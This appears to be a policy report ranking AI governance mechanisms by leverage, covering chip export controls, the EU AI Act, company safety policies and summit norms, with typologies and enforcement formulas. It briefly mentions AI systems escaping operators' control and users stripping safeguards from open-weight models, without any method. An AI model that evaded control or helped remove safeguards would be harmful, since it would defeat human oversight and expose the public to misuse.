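# Ranking AI governance mechanisms by leverage: export controls, statutes, voluntary frameworks and norm-setting compared

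## What AI governance mechanisms are and what leverage means

Following *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, this report defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, build, deploy and use artificial intelligence. A governance mechanism is a single tool, such as a licence rule, a statute, a company pledge or a shared principle, meant to change what the builders, sellers or users of AI do. These tools vary greatly in force. An American exporter who knowingly ships a controlled chip without a licence can go to prison, while a government that signs a summit declaration and then ignores it can expect little more than criticism.

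Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governing rarely means absolute control. More often, it means giving people reasons to comply, through fines and liability or through rewards such as legal protection and easier market access. Comparing mechanisms therefore means comparing how far each one shifts behaviour, which depends partly on the stage of AI production at which it applies.

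### Where someone can steer AI, and who holds the wheel

Making and using an AI system, such as one that assesses loan applications, involves five steps: chip design and manufacture, data centres, model training, release, and use. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, describe nearly the same steps but list cloud platforms separately.

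Very few companies control the chip step. According to the OECD note, the American firm Nvidia has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors that AI developers use, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only one to have commercialised the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A step like this is called a chokepoint because the few firms or states that control it can cut others off. The three companies answer to three different governments, so Washington needs help from its partners to close the whole chokepoint.

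Chips also appeal to policymakers for other reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares data, algorithms and computing power (compute), the technical inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count, and a cluster of thousands of chips draws enough electricity to be noticeable. This advantage could fade, because a country with its own chip industry would escape control through the central supply chain, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic risk, points out. China has started to build such an industry. The OECD note cites an estimate that Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%.

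The owners at the data-centre step are mostly large cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Ownership matters because a customer can use a chip remotely without taking delivery of it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote use. The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that exporters will need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that would give Chinese-headquartered companies, among others, remote access to compute equivalent to more than roughly 750 high-end Nvidia chips.

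Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity in December 2025 is the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from about 1.25 million to 2.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity, so a rule that binds data-centre owners can affect them too. But many tasks fall to the developer alone. Ball's examples include checking training data for security holes, hardening a model against attempts to break its safeguards, and giving governments a chance to test it before release.

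The developer also decides how to release a model. It can keep the model on servers it controls and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can copy and run the model. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use, and that a malicious user can frequently remove the safeguards with little compute. Governments can also influence release. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

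Control is dispersed at the last step, where employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and hundreds of millions of individuals decide how to use AI. The nearest thing to a chokepoint there is the handful of app stores and search engines through which people find AI systems. The European Commission sent questions to these gatekeepers on 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) lists Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta as recipients.

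Regulators face a trade-off along the chain from chips to use. Officials who license chips deal with only a few companies but can hardly know whether a buyer will train a model for tutoring or for weapons, while officials who police use can see the harm but have millions of users to watch.

### Four kinds of mechanism

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods to certain places, users or uses without government permission. For example, Nvidia and AMD need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared the Chinese technology company Tencent to buy 150,000 of these chips, as Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

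The EU AI Act is a statute, passed by a legislature, that gives powers to regulators. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

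A company's safety policy is a voluntary framework. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that describes the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it intends to apply if it finds them. No law required Anthropic to write the first version in 2023, and the company can change the policy itself.

Norm-setting means creating shared expectations without penalties, as governments do at summits. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in England. They agreed that the most capable models could do serious harm and that governments should cooperate on the risks, but the declaration provides for no inspections or fines.

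### Leverage as a difference between two worlds

Leverage is how much a mechanism changes the behaviour that matters for a stated goal, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

Take an invented statute that requires developers to run safety tests before each release. Inspectors look at 100 releases and find that developers tested 90. Compliance is 90%, which sounds splendid. But suppose that developers would have tested 80 of the 100 anyway, because customers asked for it or because they feared a scandal. With p₁ for the rate under the statute and p₀ for the rate without it, the leverage is

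p₁ − p₀ = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10,

or ten releases in every hundred.

Causal theorists split this gap in two further ways, and *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), a paper on testing moderation policies in simulated online communities, recommends reporting both. The probability of necessity is the chance that a tested release would have gone untested without the statute. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the statute would bring about a test where there would otherwise have been none. If the statute never discourages anyone from testing, and nothing else differs between the two worlds, the formulas are simple:

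- necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.10 / 0.90, about 11%
- sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%

Eight out of nine tested releases would have been tested without the statute, yet it led developers to test half of the releases they would otherwise have left untested. That effect matters if the additional releases were ten models that could help someone attack a power grid, but hardly at all if they were ten harmless chatbots. The simulation paper makes a similar point about thresholds, that an intervention can do much to prevent severe escalation in an online discussion while providing little evidence about everyday civility.

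Leverage can also be negative. If a chip ban prompts a rival to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built, the ban may slow the rival this year but leave it moving faster ten years from now.

A governance mechanism can be legally strict and still have little leverage, though people easily confuse the two. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can now fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, but the unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Act may still be effective, since a company may comply for fear of a fine that nobody ever imposes, but the size of the fine is weak evidence of the Act's leverage. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports, is a starker American example. It was published in January 2025, and the Commerce Department rescinded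 it in November 2026 and said it had never been enforced, according to The Vanguard USA.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers write down how each harm comes about before they choose where to intervene, and rank interventions by "causal leverage" instead of political salience. Otherwise they may target something visible that accompanies the harm instead of what causes it.

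Leverage measures how strongly a mechanism pushes towards a goal, so a high-leverage mechanism is not necessarily a good one. Officials in Washington and Beijing could agree on exactly how far export controls had set back Chinese AI and still disagree about whether that was desirable. A rule may also achieve its goal but cause losses in trade or privacy that outweigh the benefit.

### Strong for which goal?

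How much leverage a mechanism has depends on the goal. Three goals recur in arguments about AI policy, and they concern different people's behaviour.

One goal is to slow a rival state's AI, which in practice usually means American efforts to hold back China. Success depends on how much compute the rival's developers can get and how fast their models improve. Another goal is to prevent a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer, whether through an attack that its model makes possible or through a system that escapes its operators' control. That depends on how a few companies test, secure and release their most capable models. The remaining goal is to protect people affected by AI decisions, such as a job applicant rejected by screening software or a borrower marked down by a scoring model. Their treatment depends on thousands of employers and lenders, few of which have trained a large model.

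A chip export licence, by contrast, acts directly on a rival's supply of compute. That is where it has leverage, if it has any. It does almost nothing for a job applicant in Madrid who was rejected by software, because that software may run on a modest server that no export rule covers. Even Sastry and colleagues, who advocate governing AI through compute, accept this limit. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, and they list low-compute specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the problems the approach may miss.

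By contrast, the AI Act's rules on recruitment software could help job applicants a good deal, but they don't restrict anyone's access to chips.

Export licensing has less direct influence on the risk of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. The five developers in Epoch's explorer all belong to American companies, which need no export licence to use chips in the United States. Licensing may reduce the risk indirectly, since a company with a longer lead over foreign competitors can more easily delay a risky release, but the licence doesn't require it to do so.

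### Why nobody has a clean measurement

This comparison is difficult because only one of the two worlds exists. In a simulation, a researcher can create both. *From Plausible to Causal* calls for paired runs from the same starting point, one with the intervention and one without, repeated until the difference is clear. Researchers can't do this with the actual chip trade, because they can't rerun the past few years without export controls.

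Mechanisms also overlap in practice, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures in November 2026 showing that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, about a quarter, as The Straits Times reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The difference of 2.5 million does not reliably measure how many chips licensing kept out of China, because a company can apply for more than it expects to sell, and it was unclear how many of the approved chips were ever shipped. The Chinese government also restricted sales. It first allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the chips in question, only in the quarter before August 2026, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese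 tech giants*. Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had approved. Beijing's restrictions would have held down sales even without the American licence rule. It is less clear whether Nvidia would still have halted shipments, since political pressure in Washington could be part of the reason. We don't know how many chips would have gone to China without the rule, but the number is probably well below 3.4 million.

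Pledges raise a different problem, because companies choose whether to make them. If developers that sign up to a safety standard are later more careful than those that didn't, the standard may have changed their behavior, or they may already have been more careful when they signed.

Researchers sometimes look to older technologies for evidence. *Advanced AI Governance* lists Do Not Track, a browser setting that websites were free to ignore, among the failures of governance without binding law, and ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, among the mixed results. These cases offer some evidence, but a frontier developer with a handful of competitors is in a very different position from a website that depends on advertising.

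Most of the rules are also new. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so there are only a few months of enforcement to study. The AI Act's requirements for recruitment and credit-scoring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, and until then researchers can measure only how companies prepare for them.

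## How to sort the mechanisms into layers

We can learn about a new rule by treating it as a case of something older, such as the fines for polluters and banks that researchers have studied for decades. *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons*, a retrospective on a well-known classification of government tools, suggests doing this to make evaluations more useful.

Comparing an old case with a new one only helps if both work in the same way, which their names don't show. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI rules in five jurisdictions, points out that the British government described its approach as "AI regulation" although it contained no binding requirements. People use the same phrase for the EU AI Act, which imposes fines. Citizens who confuse the two may trust AI products more than they should. The study therefore compares only binding texts, on eleven metrics including adoption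 status, enforcement and sanctions. That is sensible for its purpose, but it leaves no way to compare a chip licence with a company pledge.

### Three ways to sort government tools

Political scientists call these tools policy instruments and have produced many lists of them. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* summarises six, one of which has 62 sub-categories. Three of the shorter lists have had wide influence, and each starts from a different question.

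*Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022) lists the four government resources Christopher Hood identified in 1983: information, legal authority, money and organisation (people, buildings and equipment). A government can use each resource either to find out what is going on or to change it, which makes eight classes. Export licensing draws mainly on authority, but it also needs organisation, because staff have to read applications and inspect shipments. Margetts (2015) says that any policy is a mixture of the four.

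Evert Vedung sorted policy instruments by how much force a government uses. His three classes are regulation, economic means and information, which he also called sticks, carrots and sermons. Force also varies within each class. For example, a prohibition coerces more than a licence does, and a compulsory label more than a published ranking.

Schneider and Ingram (1990), in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, began with the people whom a policy is supposed to influence, and asked why they aren't already doing what the government wants. They found five reasons that policy can address. Applied to a developer that releases models without safety tests, these would be:

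- It doesn't think the law requires tests. The remedy is authority, a clear instruction from government.
- Testing doesn't pay. The remedy is an incentive, which may be a reward or a penalty.
- It lacks the staff or the knowledge. The remedy is capacity, such as training or money.
- It thinks the danger is nonsense. The remedy is symbolic and hortatory, an appeal to values.
- Nobody knows what a good test looks like. The remedy is learning, through trials and evaluation.

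A heavy fine would do little to help a developer that doesn't know how to test. Hood's scheme doesn't show this, because it describes the resources the government uses, not what is holding the developer back.

### What researchers gain and lose by choosing one

The categories in one scheme do not match those in another. Capano and Engeli give the example of a sanction, which Vedung counts as regulation because it coerces, while Schneider and Ingram count it as an incentive because people obey to avoid it. Vedung treats tariffs as economic means, while Schneider and Ingram treat them as authority because a tariff lays down a rule. Two researchers using different schemes could therefore read the same laws, count how often a government relies on authority, and reach different totals without either making a mistake.

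Capano and Engeli compare five typologies and find that each gains one advantage by giving up another. Vedung's three classes are the simplest, and they suit a researcher comparing how coercive governments are across countries. But they put taxes and subsidies in the same class, and whatever is neither regulation nor money tends to end up under "information".

Hood's resources exist in nearly every political system, so researchers in different countries are more likely to code them alike, though they still have to decide which resource matters most when a tool uses several. His scheme has a larger gap for this report because it starts from what governments own. Capano and Engeli mention gender quotas that professional associations introduced in the corporate sector without government involvement. Hood's typology would leave out these quotas, and it would leave out a company's AI safety policy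 for the same reason.

Of the five schemes, Schneider and Ingram's best explains why a tool works. It is less reliable, though, because researchers have to infer what policymakers assumed about people, and policymakers sometimes disguise those assumptions. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, added a small employee contribution to Social Security so he could present the programme as insurance.

Capano and Engeli advise researchers to choose the typology that fits their question instead of inventing another, which would probably have the same faults. The four layers in this comparison (control of a physical input, legal duty, self-imposed commitment and shared expectation) could be criticised on those grounds. But they cover a single policy field, as existing typologies for energy and innovation policy do, and they can include tools that no government designed. They are based partly on Schneider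 and Ingram's interest in why people act, and they share the weakness that somebody has to judge motives.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which binds, from soft law, which binds loosely or not at all. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces this contrast with three questions about a rule.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. It is strong when a treaty declares that a diplomatic mission's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". It is weaker when a treaty contains an escape clause or requires a state only to "endeavor" to do something. It is lowest when the parties write that they don't intend to create legal duties.

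Precision is how clearly the rule describes the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves someone to decide later what counts as reckless.

Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. A court that issues binding decisions is at the top of the scale, and a forum for negotiation is near the bottom. An organisation that gathers information and monitors behaviour but cannot give orders is in between.

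The answers can be recorded with a capital letter for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, which need not mean zero. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on obligation, precision and delegation, so it gets {O,P,D}. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer set binding and detailed rules but delegated little authority to carry them out, so it gets {O,P,-}. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security accord between the Cold War blocs, was explicitly non-binding and moderately precise, and it delegated almost no authority, so it gets {-,p,-}. A treaty with qualified duties, fairly clear wording and no third party to judge compliance would get {o,p,-}.

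The three qualities can vary independently, and one can make up for another. America's Sherman Act bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which is vague, but courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase covers. Abbott and colleagues treat this combination of vague wording and strong courts as nearly equal to the hardest law. They give obligation the most weight when ordering combinations from harder to softer, then delegation, then precision, but warn against reading the result as a strict ranking.

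They wrote about relations between states, but they took domestic statutes as the model of hard law, so their scheme applies easily to most AI rules. It needs one adjustment for company policies, where delegation has to mean that the company has given an outsider authority over how the policy applies.

### Building the layers

The first step is to decide what counts as a single mechanism. A country is too large a unit, because the United States runs a chip licensing system backed by prison sentences and also sponsors voluntary pledges. Even a single document can be too large. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, as binding regulation mainly because one provision made developers of large models report how much compute they had used in training.

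The provision is therefore a better unit. Schneider and Ingram suggest a similar approach for policy tools in general, in which each tool is split into small pieces, the pieces are scored separately, and the scores are then combined. They add that even a single statement can score high on more than one dimension, so small units reduce the overlap but don't eliminate it. Sorting by provision also makes the list longer, and we may forget that provisions in the same law support each other.

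Mechanisms can be sorted by the pressure that makes their target comply. A provision's layer, like its leverage, depends on the goal being considered. For example, American exporters apply for chip licences because the law requires it, but the rule's goal is to slow Chinese AI developers, who train smaller models because they are short of chips, not because they are obeying American law. If the target is whoever the goal concerns, the licence rule belongs under control of a physical input. Someone studying whether American exporters respect the law could reasonably put the same rule under legal duty.

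To assign a layer, imagine that the target goes its own way, and ask what happens next:

1. If it cannot proceed because someone withholds a chip or a machine, the layer is control of a physical input.
2. If it can proceed, but a regulator or court can punish it or order it to stop, the layer is legal duty.
3. If it has only broken a promise that it made in its own name, the layer is self-imposed commitment.
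4. If it has made no specific promise and has merely departed from what others expect of it, the layer is shared expectation.

Stopping at the first answer that applies keeps each provision out of a second layer. This separation is partly set by the method, because a provision may exert several pressures at once and the order of the questions determines which one counts.

Capano and Engeli cite a second requirement for any good typology, that its classes together cover everything. The four layers don't meet it, because they have no place for a subsidy for a chip factory or a grant for safety research. Hood would classify both as money, and Vedung would call them carrots. A complete inventory of AI policy would need at least one more layer, for payment, but the four layers are enough to sort export controls, statutes, voluntary frameworks and norms.

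### Six provisions, coded

The table records what each provision requires and who has power over it, but does not measure how well it has worked. The state audit law is invented, to keep its terms simple. It requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and lets the state's attorney general sue those that don't. The White House accord is a real agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

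| Provision | Layer | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China | Control of a physical input | {O,P,D} | Exporters risk criminal penalties. Technical limits determine which chips need a licence. The Commerce Department rules on applications and courts try offenders. |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Legal duty | {O,p,D} | The duties bind providers. A requirement to have a copyright policy leaves room for interpretation. The European Commission can evaluate models and impose fines. |
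| State audit law (invented) | Legal duty | {O,P,D} | Developers must comply. It is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. A court decides disputes. |
| White House accord | Self-imposed commitment | {-,p,d} | Nobody can enforce it in law. An outside auditor and a board committee are specific steps, but "internal controls" could mean many things. Auditors can examine a company but not compel it. |
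| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Self-imposed commitment | {-,p,-} | The company can rewrite it. The policy names dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but Anthropic judges whether a model has reached them. No outsider can overrule its reading. |
| OECD AI Principles | Shared expectation | {-,-,d} | They are non-binding. Governments have wide discretion over how to apply them. The OECD tracks national AI policies but cannot rule on them. |

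Some of these letters are debatable. The accord's "d" depends on whether auditors get real access and whether the overseer Trump promised to appoint has real work to do. With a compliant auditor and an idle overseer, it would drop to a dash. The chip rule's "P" applies only to who needs a licence. An exporter can look that up, but not whether officials will grant one, so the approval test would deserve a lower mark if it had its own row.

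The chip rule and the invented audit law have the same three letters but belong to different layers. Both are hard law, but an American developer with a legal duty to hire an auditor can break the law and risk going to court, while a Chinese developer without chips has no such option. The OECD Principles score higher on delegation than Anthropic's policy, although the policy is much more specific about what a developer should do. Layers therefore have to be assigned separately from the letters.

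The accord may not have been voluntary in any meaningful sense, since Nvidia needs export licences from the government whose president invited it to sign. But the sorting depends only on why a company keeps a pledge, which may differ from why it signed. If a signatory could expect to lose its licences for breaking the accord, the provision would have to move to another layer.

### Provisions that straddle two layers

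In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in return for export licences. The deal combines a ban, a permission and a payment, and each of the older typologies would classify at least part of it differently.

Schneider and Ingram distinguish sanctions, which express disapproval and are meant to stop an activity, from charges, which only limit or allocate it. A fee proportional to a polluter's emissions is a charge. A revenue share looks like one too, since a government that takes a cut of each sale doesn't appear to want the sales to end.

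The effect on the Chinese buyer is easy to work out with an invented price. If a chip sells for $10,000 and the exporter hands over 15%, it keeps $8,500. To keep the full $10,000 it would have to charge

$10,000 / 0.85 ≈ $11,765,

or about 18% more. Even if the exporter passed on the entire cost, a buyer paying 18% extra would be far better placed than one that could not buy the chip.

Splitting the deal into provisions resolves most of the difficulty. The licence requirement is still control of a physical input. The payment term is a legal duty on the exporter, meant to raise revenue. The higher price, which may discourage some Chinese buyers, is economic pressure that doesn't fit any of the four layers.

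Purchasing conditions can put the same standard in different layers for different companies. For example, a government department might buy software only from suppliers that follow a voluntary standard for managing AI risks. For a supplier that has signed a contract, following the standard is a legal duty, because the department can go to court. For a company that sells only to consumers, it is still a self-imposed commitment, if the company has adopted it at all. A company deciding whether to bid is weighing a financial inducement, which is how Schneider and Ingram class contracts. To find the layer, one therefore has to read the contract as well as the standard, and ask which company is the target. Combinations like this are common enough that *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) discusses hard and soft law as complements as well as alternatives and antagonists.

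Reporting rules are harder to split. If a statute makes developers publish their safety test results, the legal duty covers only publishing. A developer with poor results may then improve its tests because it fears bad press. Capano and Engeli note that a reporting requirement can be a learning tool when it helps people correct their mistakes, or an incentive when publication brings blame and shame. Publishing belongs in the legal duty layer and the better testing in the shared expectation layer, even though the same provision led to both. The researcher therefore has to classify each behaviour separately instead of the provision as a whole.

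### Kind of pressure and strength of pressure

A table with the licence at the top and the principles at the bottom may lead readers to assume that pressure weakens from top to bottom, which many scholars would dispute. Abbott and colleagues insist that law and non-law lie on a continuum, with no bright line between them. Guzman and Meyer (2010) observe in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached consensus on the long-standing concept of soft law.

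A legally soft tool can even bind more in practice than a hard one. States sign some legally binding treaties that everyone expects them to ignore if circumstances change, whereas a declaration without legal force can gradually change what governments regard as normal. Similarly, a vague rule can constrain behavior more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues describe drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 below their usual speed. A sign saying "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 doesn't slow them at all.

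The AI Diffusion Rule was binding law, but it was not enforced. A developer that held back a model for a month to comply with its own safety policy might have changed its behaviour more than many exporters did under the rule.

A layer identifies the kind of pressure a mechanism applies, not its strength. Abbott and colleagues defined legalization by the features of rules and deliberately left out compliance, because otherwise nobody could investigate whether more legalized rules produce more compliance. Similarly, if "legal duty" meant "pressure that works", the claim that statutes have more leverage than pledges would be true by definition, and we could not use evidence to test it.

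This seems right, but it works better for some layers than for others. A missing chip and a court order are clearly different kinds of pressure, but a self-imposed commitment is harder to tell apart from a shared expectation, since a company that breaks its own promise suffers mainly if customers, staff or rival firms expected it to keep the promise. Those two layers differ largely in who made the promise and how specific it was. Legal duty also covers more than one motive. Schneider and Ingram note that a surprising number of motorists stop at a red light late at night with no other car in sight. Cutting a statute's maximum fine would change little if AI companies comply the way those motorists do, but it could change a great deal if they comply only because they fear the fine.

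## Three criteria: enforcement authority, reach and reversibility

Three criteria help show whether a mechanism applies enough pressure to change anything. Enforcement authority is the legal power to detect and punish breaches, and the capacity and will to use it. Reach is the share of the relevant actors or activity that a mechanism covers, after subtracting evasion. Reversibility can mean either how easily a rule can be withdrawn or how far its effects can be undone.

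The table scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The reversibility scale covers only withdrawal and is inverted to measure durability, so a higher number means a rule is harder to withdraw.

| Score | Enforcement authority | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody answers for compliance | One organisation | The author can change it alone overnight |
| 1 | Self-policing and public criticism | A few organisations that chose to join, or one small jurisdiction | The executive can change it alone |
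| 2 | An official body can ask for information and name offenders, but cannot fine them | One input or group of countries, with large evasion | The executive must first consult the public or persuade an independent body |
| 3 | A regulator can inspect and fine, but seldom does | Most relevant actors, with moderate evasion | A legislature or many states must agree |
| 4 | Officials or courts are using criminal penalties or the loss of a licence | Nearly all relevant actors | Change takes a treaty amendment or a constitutional amendment |

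The steps are ranked but not evenly spaced, so going from 3 to 4 may matter far more than going from 0 to 1. A higher score isn't always better, since a bad rule does more damage if it is durable.

Step 2 on the enforcement scale covers laws that carry no penalties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives Japan as an example. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, allows the government to request information, issue guidance and disclose non-compliance, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies.

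Some mechanisms fall between two steps. A law that carries prison sentences but has never been used to prosecute anyone scores 3, because a mechanism must have been used to reach step 4. A regulator that fines companies every month but cannot jail anyone or revoke a licence scores 4 if breaking the rule costs companies more than they gain, and 3 otherwise. To apply that test, we need a way to value a fine that a company may never have to pay.

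### What a possible fine is worth

Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treats law enforcement as a set of choices about public policy. A government chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of catching and convicting an offender. It also chooses the size of the punishment and its form. For a company deciding whether to obey, the chance and the size combine into an expected sanction:

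expected sanction = probability of punishment × penalty.

Consider a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, under a law with a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as the EU AI Act has for providers of general-purpose models. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of receiving that fine, the expected sanction is

0.05 × €1.2 billion = €60 million.

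The company then compares €60 million with what it would gain by breaking the rule. Obeying is cheaper if skipping a safety test saves €20 million, but breaking the rule pays if skipping the test brings in €90 million by getting a model to market before a rival's. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the chance of punishment at which the company would be indifferent, here 90 / 1,200, or 7.5%. To deter the company, the regulator could raise the chance of punishment above 7.5%, or the legislature could raise the maximum fine above 4.5% of turnover.

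Outsiders rarely know how much a company would gain by not complying. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get round the EU AI Act, cites estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models and raises development costs by as much as 17%. A saving of €400,000 is tiny compared with an expected sanction of €60 million, but 17% of a €1 billion project is €170 million, nearly three times that sanction. The 17% is an upper estimate for AI projects in general, though, and may not hold for one that large.

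A company may also lose customers when it is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this loss to the fine in an illustration based on Indian data-protection penalties. Compliance costs the firm 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to its reputation is worth another 1 billion. With a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, the expected loss is

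0.15 × (2.5 billion + 1 billion) = 525 million rupees,

or about five times the cost of complying. The firm should obey as long as that chance stays above 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches, not the size of the fine, is what limits compliance. That follows from the numbers it chose, with a fine 25 times the cost of compliance. Where the fine is small, better detection achieves little. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, worth €10,000, and suggests that some firms may fear bad publicity more.

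People don't always respond to fines as the formula predicts. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an experimental study of language models, reviews evidence on human behaviour, including a well-known study of a day-care centre that introduced a fine for collecting children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. The paper also describes Tom Tyler's theory that people obey the law mainly because they regard the authority behind it as legitimate.

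The evidence on companies gives some support to the emphasis on detection. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a response to that work, identifies more frequent inspections as especially important and adds that mixing several kinds of intervention also reduces corporate crime. Developers of frontier AI may react differently from the firms in those studies, but these findings are a good reason to base the top of the enforcement scale on how often officials use their powers instead of on the maximum penalty.

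Officials may also choose not to punish. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how this can weaken a law that holds companies responsible for results, however careful they were. The regulator publishes guidance on how to comply, and its enforcement policy states or implies that a company that followed the guidance will only have to fix the problem for the future. The regulator also finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, since no system prevents every one. In practice the strict duty becomes something like due diligence, which is more demanding than reasonable care but much less demanding than an absolute obligation. For a company that follows the guidance, the 5% in the example above might fall almost to zero. The regulator may accept this because it gives companies a strong reason to read the guidance.

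### Reach after evasion

Reach has a simple formula:

reach = coverage × (1 − share that evades).

Suppose 20 companies rent out AI chips and a new rule makes them check who their customers are. Sixteen are within the rule's jurisdiction, so coverage is 0.80. Four of those 16 ignore the rule, so the share that evades is 0.25 and the share that complies is 0.75. Reach is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 12 of the 20 companies.

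Extending a rule to more companies can reduce its reach if a smaller share of them comply. If the government extended the rule to 19 companies but half of them ignored it, reach would fall to 0.95 (coverage) × 0.50 (compliance), or about 0.48. Legislators who want to widen a rule should ask whether inspectors can enforce it at the larger number of companies.

The result also depends on what we count. If the 16 companies own 80% of the chips, and the four that ignore the rule own only 5% of those chips, reach measured in chips is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. That is the better figure if the goal is to slow a rival state, because total computing power is what matters. If the goal is to stop a terrorist group from renting chips, even 0.76 is misleading, because the group needs only one careless supplier.

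Companies can avoid a rule without breaking it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the EU AI Act's high compliance costs and heavy fines tempt companies to keep to the letter of the law while escaping as many of its requirements as they can. It calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. A company can reduce the law's reach legally by redesigning a product so that the law no longer applies, which lowers coverage, or it can risk penalties by hiding a product from inspectors, which increases the share that evades.

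Enforcement and reach can concern different people. Exporters have to obey a chip licence rule, so the enforcement score depends on how likely they are to be punished for breaking it. But if the goal is to slow Chinese AI, reach depends on how much of the computing power available to Chinese developers the rule controls. An agency could catch every American exporter that breaks the rule, and the rule could still have limited reach because Chinese developers buy chips made in China.

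A score of 0 for reach means the narrowest reach rather than none, so a safety policy that binds a single developer scores 0 even if that developer trains a fifth of all frontier models. Reach also counts companies that would have behaved the same way without the rule, so high reach does not guarantee high leverage.

### Withdrawing a rule and undoing its effects

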